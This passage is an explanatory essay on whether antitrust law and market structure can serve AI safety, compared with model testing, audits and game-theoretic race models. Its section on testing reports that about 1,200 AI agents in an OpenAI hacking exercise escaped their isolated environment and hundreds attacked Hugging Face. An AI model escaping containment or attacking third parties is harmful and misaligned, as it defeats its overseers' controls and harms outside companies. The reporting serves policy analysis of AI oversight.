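# Antitrust and Market Structure as Tools for AI Safety, Compared with Model Testing

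## How concentrated is the AI industry, and what can competition law do about it?

Antitrust law, called competition law outside the United States, is the law against cartels, unlawful monopolies and harmful mergers. Legislators wrote it with oil, railways and steel in mind, but in the last few years economists, lawyers and AI researchers have debated whether it could also make AI development safer.

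Market structure means how many firms there are at each stage of an industry, how large they are, and who owns or supplies whom. A handful of companies, called frontier labs, develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They depend on a few cloud and chip companies for computing power and much of their money. Some people want the law to break these firms up or restrain them, for two reasons. The first is racing, in which a lab with rivals close behind may develop faster, or with less care, than it would otherwise choose. The second is the economic and political power that so few firms would hold if AI becomes as useful as its makers expect. Opponents reply that a regulator can watch a few firms more easily than many, and that breaking up a lab may only add another competitor to the race.

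Model testing, the more familiar safety tool, means evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before or after its release. A tester might check whether the model can break into computer networks or help someone make a pathogen.

### From chips to applications

The supply chain begins with chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that train and run large AI models. It relies on firms with even fewer rivals, including TSMC of Taiwan, which manufactures the chips, and ASML of the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the circuits. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98 percent of the market for graphics processors in data centres. That figure is a little misleading because it covers only one type of chip. Google designs its own AI chips, and *Who owns the world’s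 compute?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Google holds about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022. Around three quarters of Google's share, or nearly a fifth of the total, comes from its own chips. When all makers' chips are counted, Nvidia's share of AI computing power is a little over 60 percent.

Cloud companies buy the chips, install them in data centres and rent out the computing power. Businesses worldwide spent $129 billion on cloud infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q1 2026*. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, citing the market research firm Synergy, reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67 percent of such spending in the second quarter. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*, also citing Synergy, puts Amazon's share at 28 percent, Microsoft's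 at 21 and Google's at 14 in the last quarter of 2025. Those shares add up to 63 percent, but the two totals may not rest on the same base, so the difference is not reliable evidence of growth.

These numbers cover all cloud business, including much web hosting and data storage unrelated to AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. The data miss some owners, but they are the best evidence that some part of the chain is becoming more concentrated.

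The leading American frontier labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, and the strongest Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Google DeepMind belongs to Google and uses its chips and data centres, so a single company is present at every stage. OpenAI, by contrast, reportedly rents most of its computing power on long-term contracts, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes. Several cloud companies also own stakes in the labs that rent from them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips and finds that frontier labs use less than half of it, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares may grow quickly.

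The last stage of the chain is applications, the products through which most people use a model. Microsoft has built models into Office, and Google has built them into Gmail. Many smaller firms rent a model from a lab and adapt it. A hospital group, for example, might train one further on its own treatment records. A firm can enter this stage without paying to train a frontier model, and a tutoring app does not compete with a legal research tool, so a single market share for the whole stage would mean little. But the labs have some influence over which firms succeed. Korinek and Vipra point out that OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors.

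### The laws

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law passed in 1890, forbids agreements between separate firms that unreasonably restrain trade. Two labs would violate it if they agreed to fix the price of access to their models, but not if they matched each other's listed prices without an agreement. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly restricts anticompetitive agreements in Europe, with a written exception for those that bring progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit.

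Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which applies to a firm acting alone, forbids monopolising a market or attempting to. Courts take this to mean gaining or keeping monopoly power by improper means, so a lab that won every customer with a better model would not break this law. The European counterpart, Article 102, forbids a dominant firm from abusing its position. It is stricter than American law in some respects. For example, it can treat an unfairly high price as an abuse, while American law lets a monopolist charge what it likes.

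Section 7 of the Clayton Act (1914) forbids a firm to buy another's shares or assets where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The word "may" lets the government stop a deal before it does any harm. Section 7 covers partial stakes as well as full takeovers, whereas the EU's Merger Regulation generally applies only when the buyer gains control.

Firms can get much of the benefit of a merger without a conventional purchase. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller lab, alongside a $650 million licensing deal. Korinek and Vipra call such deals "acquisitions-by-proxy" and list similar ones between Amazon and the start-up Adept, and between Google DeepMind and Character.ai.

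Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act (1914) bans "unfair methods of competition". It is more loosely worded than the Sherman Act and covers somewhat more conduct, but only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, can enforce it. The FTC can also demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. In January 2024, it used this power to ask about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

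The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 has no American equivalent. It lets the European Commission designate very large platforms as "gatekeepers" and impose duties on them without first proving an abuse. For example, gatekeepers may not freely combine personal data from their different services, and Korinek and Vipra suggest a similar rule for companies that own both a cloud business and an AI lab. As adopted, the Act covers cloud computing and virtual assistants but has no category for AI models, so a lab would most likely come under it through some other service it runs.

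These laws all protect competition in some sense, but none of them mentions catastrophic risk. A government that wanted to break up a lab for safety reasons would have to prove a violation of competition law or get a new statute passed.

Once a court or agency has found a violation, it can choose between two kinds of remedy. A structural remedy changes who owns what, through a break-up or the sale of a stake. A conduct remedy leaves ownership alone and tells the firm what it must or must not do. If a cloud company owned a large part of one lab and withheld computing power from rival labs, an order to sell the stake would be a structural remedy, and an order to rent computing power to every lab on the same terms would be a conduct remedy.

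### Putting a number on concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. It ranges from close to zero for a market of countless tiny firms to 10,000 (100 squared) for a monopoly.

Suppose four firms have market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The index is then 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If a court splits the largest firm into two firms with 20 percent each, the 1,600 becomes 400 + 400, and the index falls to 2,200. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is "highly concentrated" above 1,800, so this one is highly concentrated both before and after the break-up.

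Real markets can be less concentrated than their reputation suggests. By Synergy's market share figures for the end of 2025, the three big cloud companies contribute 784 + 441 + 196 = 1,421 points. No other provider can have a larger share than Google's 14 percent, so the rest can add at most 473 points. The cloud market's total is therefore between about 1,420 and 1,900, which is near or below the threshold.

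One serious weakness of the index is that it is calculated as if firms were independent of one another. Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023 OpenAI had 39 percent of the market for generative AI and Microsoft had 30 percent. Counted as two firms, they add 2,421 points to the index. But Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, and its AI products ran on OpenAI's models. If they are counted as one firm with 69 percent, they add 4,761 points. Economists have devised versions of the index that account for partial ownership, but using them requires deciding how much control a given stake confers, which is usually what is in dispute.

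For anyone worried about racing, the index's bigger omission is how close the labs are in capability. Shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent could describe four labs with equally good models, or one lab two years ahead of three others that have kept their customers. The index is 3,000 in both cases, though the pressure to cut corners would surely differ. Epoch AI combines the results of many separate tests to score models on a common scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its table of May 2026, the best model from OpenAI scored about 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. The uncertainty around each score is wider than the gap between first and fourth. Labs have released stronger models since then, but the example still shows that labs with unequal shares of customers can have almost equally capable models.

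The hypothetical break-up lowers the index by 800 points. If both halves keep the original firm's model and enough staff to improve it, the break-up also raises the number of competitors from four to five, and two of them start with the same model.

### Does frontier AI tend towards monopoly?

The choice of remedy depends on whether the economics of frontier AI favour a single firm. If they do, a break-up would only delay the market's return to concentration, and it might be wiser to regulate the remaining firm like an electricity company. If they don't, enforcers may have little to fix at this stage of the supply chain.

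A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing quantity Q, and two firms would produce Q₁ and Q₂, then C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂). Water pipes are the standard example, since a second network under the same street would double the cost and bring no more water.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the most capable AI models have "a tendency towards natural monopoly". Training a model costs a great deal but answering one more question costs very little, so the average cost falls as the number of users grows. Early leaders also get first access to scarce chips, data and engineers. Vipra and Korinek expected plenty of competition among less capable models. They recommended that antitrust authorities keep the market open to newcomers, and that regulators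 set quality standards, including safety standards, much as they do for public utilities. They also noted that competition could make AI less safe, because a dominant lab may take more account of the risks it creates, while labs under competitive pressure may release products sooner and spend less on safety research.

The market then became more competitive. In an April 2024 draft of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) had softened the claim to a tendency towards concentration, and in their November revision they described "fierce competition". GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, but a little over a year later 16 labs had models that beat its original version. On a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers, OpenAI's top model had only a 55.3 percent chance of beating Google's, and xAI had reached third place within 17 months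 of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models, as economists expect when sellers of near-identical goods undercut one another.

Korinek and Vipra still worried that the industry could become more concentrated. Spending on computing power for frontier systems had been growing about threefold a year. If this spending grows faster than the market, the market can support fewer and fewer labs, and they thought it unclear which would grow faster. They also noted that many digital platforms went through years of costly competition before a shake-out left one or two survivors with monopoly profits.

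Their revision makes another argument, which seems to me the most important one for safety. A lab with better in-house models can use them to develop the next version faster, so the leader's lead keeps growing unless progress gets harder at the same rate.

 Korinek and Vipra add that a model able to improve itself without human help could turn such a lead into a large monopoly.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay for the Minnesota Law Review, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject the view that high fixed costs make AI a natural monopoly. They argue that whether an industry is a natural monopoly depends on how large those costs are relative to the market. They compare a training cost of perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5, and running costs of around $5 billion, with more than $10 billion in revenue. On those numbers, a second firm can afford to enter the market.

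Goldstein and Salib mainly argue that firms close behind the leader can match its models for far less money. The cost of training a model of a given quality halves roughly every eight months, so a $1 billion training run would cost about $125 million two years later. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, while DeepSeek trained its much better V3 model for a little over $5 million in late 2024. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research behind the model, but they reply that OpenAI's does too and that others can now copy DeepSeek's method. They add that railways would not have been much of a natural monopoly either if the price of laying track had halved every eight months.

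They also doubt that a large user base protects a market leader, because chatbots, unlike social networks, do not become more valuable with each new user. Labs now improve their models mainly by having them practise on hard problems with checkable answers, and user data matter little for this. Customers also have different tastes, and some will pay for two models at once. They advise antitrust authorities to do nothing for now, partly because the hope of temporary monopoly profits motivates companies to invest in innovation.

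This argument is persuasive about prices but weaker on the frontier. Goldstein and Salib attribute the labs' current losses mostly to heavy spending on research and growth. However, a lab has to keep spending on research to stay at the frontier, so leaving that money out makes the barrier to entry look lower than it is. A follower six months behind can hold down the price of older abilities, but it has no say over how the leader uses the newest ones, and new dangers will usually appear at the frontier first. If the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe took hold, a six-month lead could also matter much more. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, and they acknowledge in a footnote that those markets look substantially more concentrated than the market for models.

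So far, no AI model has kept the lead for long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch data showing that GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's capabilities index for about a year, and that no later model has stayed there much longer than three months. Since February 2024 the top model has changed 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks. The count is by model, so it seems to include cases where a lab's new model overtook its old one. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between labs, but its scores do not match Epoch's published ones, so its count warrants some caution. Even 12 changes would fit a close race much better than a monopoly.

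Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, add to the competitive pressure on the leading labs. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Four months is short enough to support Goldstein and Salib on competition. The short lag also limits what an American court could achieve by restructuring American labs, because several of the strongest open-weight developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, are Chinese companies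 that a break-up order would not affect.

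## Why does testing a model leave the market around it unchanged?

A model test examines one product of one company, whereas a break-up order acts on companies themselves. This difference matters at every stage, from the request for access to the final decision.

### From access to decision

To test whether a model can break into computer networks, for example, a tester connects one version of the model to the tools a hacker would use, has it attempt a series of break-ins on practice systems and counts how many succeed. The result holds for that version, with those tools and safeguards. If the lab releases an update a month later, the tester has to start again or assume that little has changed.

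An outside tester needs the lab's permission, because the lab controls the model. So far, even the US government has needed it. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up government reviews of "covered frontier models" before release, but the reviews are voluntary (PPC Land, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

Suppose the model succeeds at 30 percent of the break-ins. Nobody can tell from that figure whether a rival's model would do better, or whether the lab cut its safety work short because a rival was about to release a model. The lab itself usually decides what to do about the result. It can release the model, add safeguards, retrain it or limit who may use it. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model, which in June 2026 was open only to trusted partners, including big technology companies and banks, according to Fortune.

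If the model passes, the lab releases it. The lab then has as many rivals as before, the same cloud companies hold the same stakes, and the next lab to finish first will still win customers and investors. If the model fails and the lab delays it, all of this remains true, except that a rival may now finish first and collect the same reward for speed.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents escaped from their isolated test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on Astra, its next model. These decisions applied only to OpenAI's own models. They did not require any other lab to slow down, and they did not affect who owned OpenAI or how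 far behind its rivals were.

Testing models one at a time can also miss a risk that grows with the number of labs. If a rule let labs sell any model that testers gave a 2 percent or lower chance of causing a catastrophe, five labs could each pass with a model at the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the five models causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. A sixth lab with such a model would raise it to 11.4 percent, even though every model passed. No tester can measure such a risk that precisely, but any threshold applied to each model separately has the same problem.

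Testing is still useful, since a government that wants to know whether a model can help someone make a pathogen has to test the model. But safety testing and competition policy serve different purposes. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) rates AI policies on five separate aims, including safety and antitrust, so a policy can rate highly on one and very low on the other.

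### The White House Accord

The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a lot about safety but almost nothing about the market. Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text.

Each company promises four layers of controls and audits. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should also keep models from hacking into other systems. The second is an internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator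 that also assesses the controls. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company deals with their findings.

The administration met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance by the same date.

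The arrangement is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the four steps into law as the technology develops. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that President Biden brokered voluntary safety commitments with a similar group of companies in 2023, when models were much weaker.

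The Accord has gaps even as a safety measure. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't set up a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Two signatories could therefore hire different firms to run different tests, and both would keep their promise. A company must fix any serious fault an auditor finds, but none of the four layers requires it to hold the model back in the meantime.

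The Accord also has no penalties and no limit on how fast a lab may develop. In the economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), labs that sign it keep racing, since an early arrival is worth just as much to them as before. Nvidia's signature shows how little the drafters considered market structure. Nvidia sells chips to most of the other signatories, which gives it more influence over the industry than any model it has trained. But its promises under the four layers cover the safety of its models, not which labs get its chips or on what terms.

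### Could a stricter test change what speed is worth?

The Accord is easy to criticize because it is so weak. A defender of testing can reply that if a failed test could block a release, testing would change the labs' incentives even if it didn't change who owns them.

Suppose a careful lab needs 12 months to finish a model, and a rival can finish in 8 months by skipping safety work. Without a test, the hasty lab has the market to itself for four months. Now suppose neither lab may sell its model until it passes a demanding test. The hasty lab fails in month 8, spends six months repairing the model and starts selling in month 14, two months after the careful one. The test has made skipping safety work a disadvantage, but the market still has the same two labs with the same owners.

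This reply is strong, but it depends on three conditions. The test has to detect the skipped work, which is hard if nobody yet knows how to measure it. The repair has to take more time than the shortcut saved. If the hasty lab needs only two months to fix its model, it starts selling in month 10 and still wins. The rule also has to bind both labs, because a lab that escapes it gains even more from rushing.

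A lab can also benefit from a model without releasing it. A ban on release would leave intact the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra worried about, because the lab could still use the model internally.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader test in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Holland & Knight describe it, labs in democratic countries would agree on capability checkpoints. For example, a model that could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate would have to meet specified alignment standards before its lab could develop it further or deploy it. The proposal would cover the internal use of models and require competitors to coordinate. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support.

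Congress could impose a binding test without any agreement between the labs. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists several bipartisan proposals for evaluations before deployment, independent audits and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. As of late November 2026 none had become law.

Defenders of testing can also point out that assessors can look beyond a single model. Amodei's first step is to place independent evaluators inside the labs, which Anthropic has committed to do on its own. He suggested organisations such as METR, which measures what AI models can do. Embedded evaluators would have much the same access as employees to a lab's internal systems, training processes and safety practices. They could check whether the lab follows its own safety rules and report incidents as they happen. An outside tester who receives a finished model for two weeks could not tell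 that the lab had halved its safety team.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison slightly overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank supervisor represents a government that can impose penalties, while an embedded evaluator is there at the lab's invitation unless a law requires the lab to admit them.

State laws cover companies as well as models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. Illinois has gone furthest on audits. Tam notes that its law, SB 315, introduces annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

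Embedded evaluators and annual audits would fix much of what is wrong with a one-off test, but they would not remove the competitive pressure on labs. An evaluator might record that managers shortened a safety review because a competitor had announced a launch, but that evaluator works in one lab and has no authority over the competitor. Even if evaluators in five labs reported the same thing, the pressure would remain.

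### What a fixed audit cost does to a small developer

Testing rules can change the market by accident. Some audit costs hardly vary with the developer's size, because the auditor has to learn how the models work, test the controls and write a report whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

Suppose an annual audit costs $5 million, a large developer has $10 billion in revenue, and a small one has $50 million. Before paying for the audit, each earns a profit of 8 percent of revenue.

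| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Profit before the audit | $800 million | $4 million |
| Audit cost as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 10% |
| Profit after the audit | $795 million | –$1 million |

The audit barely reduces the large developer's profit but pushes the small one into a loss. With a fixed cost F and a profit margin m, a developer needs revenue of at least F/m to break even, which here is $5 million/0.08, or $62.5 million. Any developer below that size has to raise its prices, find a patient investor or sell itself to a company that already pays for an audit. The last option makes the market more concentrated, which nobody who wrote the rule intended.

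Lawmakers usually deal with this by exempting small firms. California's Act, for example, reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A threshold protects small developers but reduces the profits of firms just above it. If the hypothetical audit applied only above $500 million, a developer just below the threshold would make a profit of $40 million a year. After crossing it, the developer would need revenue of $562.5 million to make the same profit again. A firm in that range has a reason to grow slowly, or to get a partner to sell its models.

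If a court split a developer with $800 million in revenue into two equal firms, both would fall below the revenue threshold and escape duties that the original firm had to meet. The leading labs are far too large for this to affect them, but it could matter for a mid-sized developer.

Audit fees are a small expense at the frontier. The hypothetical $5 million fee is half a percent of Goldstein and Salib's estimate of the cost of training GPT-5, so a start-up that can afford the chips can also afford the audit. A slow review may do more harm than an expensive one, because a company with a single product earns nothing while it waits, whereas a company such as Google has plenty of other income. The fee itself could put developers of smaller, specialised models out of business.

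Desai (2026), who runs a company that sells AI audits, warns in *Schellman CEO* that such assurance will leave gaps across the market if it becomes too expensive for smaller firms.

Established companies may also help to write the tests. Under the Accord, the signatories will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. It makes sense to consult them, because they know more about frontier models than almost anyone in government. But suppose they agreed that every responsible developer must monitor how customers use its models. A lab that runs its models in its own data centres could comply easily, but a developer of open-weight models could not, because it cannot see what people do with a model after they download it. The standard might be sensible for safety and still remove the signatories' cheapest competition.

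The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the firms it regulates, because each firm has a lot at stake while the public's interest is spread thinly over millions of people. Carvão and colleagues add that this can happen without corruption, because the regulator depends on the industry for expertise or because people move between the two. Some opponents of antitrust waivers for the labs suspect something more deliberate.

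### Who chooses and pays the tester?

Testers work in a market too, and the structure of that market affects how honest they are. The evidence for this comes from industries that have used private testers for decades.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied private garages in New York State that test whether cars meet pollution limits. Drivers can choose any licensed garage, and most want a pass. Across 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages, those with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The law limited price competition, so leniency was one of the few ways garages could attract customers. The study compares garages that already faced different amounts of competition, so other differences between neighbourhoods could explain part of the result. But the fact that failed customers went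 elsewhere fits the leniency explanation well.

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, measured competition by Fitch's growing market share. As that share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. The ratings also corresponded less closely to bond yields, which reflect investors' own view of the risk.

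Other researchers have disputed this. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) controlled for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, on government ratings, also offers evidence against the idea that competition inflates ratings. Agencies may sometimes stay honest to protect their reputations. There is therefore fairly good evidence that competition corrupts testing by garages, but whether it corrupts rating agencies is unsettled.

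The best evidence on who should pay comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's environmental regulator in 473 factories. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

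Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, when 59 percent actually did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. Because the reforms were introduced together, the results don't show how much each one contributed. But factories were assigned to the two systems by lottery, so the reforms together almost certainly caused the improvement.

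AI auditing currently looks more like the old system in Gujarat than the new one. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, and Desai complains that the Accord does not specify who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. She describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow assignment and issues a favourable report on controls it helped to design. She wants auditors to disclose their business ties and face independent reviews of their work. These safeguards are reasonable, but the client would still choose the auditor. In autumn 2026, California passed laws to create a process for validating AI auditors, which should at least exclude those who are incompetent.

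A nonprofit evaluator that takes no fee has less reason to please the lab, but it still needs access to the lab's models, and a lab that disliked its last report could give the next model to another evaluator. Government testers don't depend on fees either, but under the June order they also need the lab's consent.

A state could copy Gujarat by charging every large developer a levy, using the money to pay auditors, and assigning them to developers itself. But Gujarat had hundreds of factories, so an auditor who offended one might never see it again. With six frontier labs and perhaps a dozen qualified auditors, each auditor would have a reason to avoid offending a lab, because they would soon be auditing it again or applying for a job there.

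## Do more competitors make a race less safe in theory?

A break-up adds a competitor to the AI race and a merger removes one. No race like this has happened before, so researchers have used game theory to work out which change is more dangerous. In most of their models, a race with fewer competitors is safer, but the opposite is true in some.

### Cutting safety to finish first

In the best-known model, from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

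A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and all choose the same safety level s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the expected gain is εes/µ. Lowering safety also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams keep lowering safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, at s = µ/(en), or they choose full safety if that number is above 1.

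More teams make this race more dangerous because each one is less likely to win, and a team that will probably lose has little reason to keep its AI safe. When µ and e both equal 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three and 80 percent with five.

The risk is higher when every team knows every other team's capability. The strongest team then always wins, and it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. It takes only as much risk as it needs to stay in front. With more teams, the top two tend to be closer together, so the winner chooses a lower s. In the same example, the probability of disaster is 67 percent for two teams, 75 percent for three and 83 percent for five. This version of the model seems closest to frontier AI, where labs publish their test scores and the best models are nearly equal.

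Adding teams can lower the risk in only one case, when each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. If capability matters much more than precautions (µ = 5, with e = 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 percent. If capability matters less (µ = 1), the same change raises the probability from 56 to 72 percent.

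Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging mergers was the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. Splitting teams would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities. That would be hard for the two halves of a broken-up lab, which would know each other very well.

Reducing enmity between teams also makes the race safer, and it doesn't require a merger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every team to donate part of its profits to good causes if it wins. If the teams value those donations as much as their own profits, a promise to give away half cuts the effective enmity in half. For three teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, this lowers the probability of disaster in the first example from 67 to 33 percent. The promise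 has to cover every competitor, and a winner with enough power might break it.

### How much delay will a lab accept?

Gan's paper has a more detailed model, which uses months and computing power instead of abstract scores. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when a model can automate machine learning engineering and ends when a model surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research, spends another 5 percent on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

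Two forces make the labs go faster than is best even for them. The first is the hazard externality, the part of the added risk that falls on others and that a lab therefore ignores. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's future profits, but a lab deciding how fast to go counts only its own loss. With three equal labs, each ignores two-thirds of the damage to the industry.

The second force is the contest for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by e^κ, where e is about 2.718 and κ measures how much arriving early matters. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. Each lab therefore has a reason to speed up. But if every lab arrived a month earlier, nobody's odds would change, so the labs gain nothing from the contest as a group.

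How fast they go depends on the "value of a month", V, which is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard over the takeoff period. Delay helps because safety researchers have longer to learn before each new level of capability. In the main scenario, V is higher when labs are moving faster. Labs that choose their own speed settle where

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB).

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a lab values the same profit a month later), Π is the winner's prize, and B is the value each lab keeps if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins.

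The condition above comes from comparing a lab's gain from arriving a month sooner with its share of the added hazard. The gain is r, plus κ(N − 1)Π/[N(Π + NB)] for better odds of winning the prize. The lab counts only one Nth of the added hazard, or V/N. Setting V/N equal to the gain and multiplying by N gives the condition. Its right-hand side is a hurdle, because a lab will accept another month of delay only if that cuts the hazard by at least that much.

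With r at 0.25 percent a month and a prize three times as large as B, the numbers are:

| | Nr | Contest part | Hurdle per month | Share of computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 0.50% | 7.5% × 1 × 3/5 = 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 0.75% | 7.5% × 2 × 3/6 = 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
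| Four labs | 1.00% | 7.5% × 3 × 3/7 = 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | – | – | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Adding a fifth lab doesn't change the last three columns, because four labs already put as much as they can into research. The common rule is a single research share that binds every lab and maximises their joint payoff. Its hurdle is only r, because one of the labs wins the prize no matter how fast they move.

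Merging two of three labs lowers the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, and adding a fourth lab raises it by 6. A common rule lowers it by 69 points, so the number of labs matters much less than whether a rule can make them all slow down.

The contest itself may also be a better target than the number of labs. Halving κ for three labs lowers the probability to 49 percent, slightly below the figure for two labs. Gan notes that arriving first matters less when customers can switch to a later model. A conduct remedy that made switching easy might therefore slow the race about as much as a merger would, without concentrating the market further.

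### Where the 75 percent comes from

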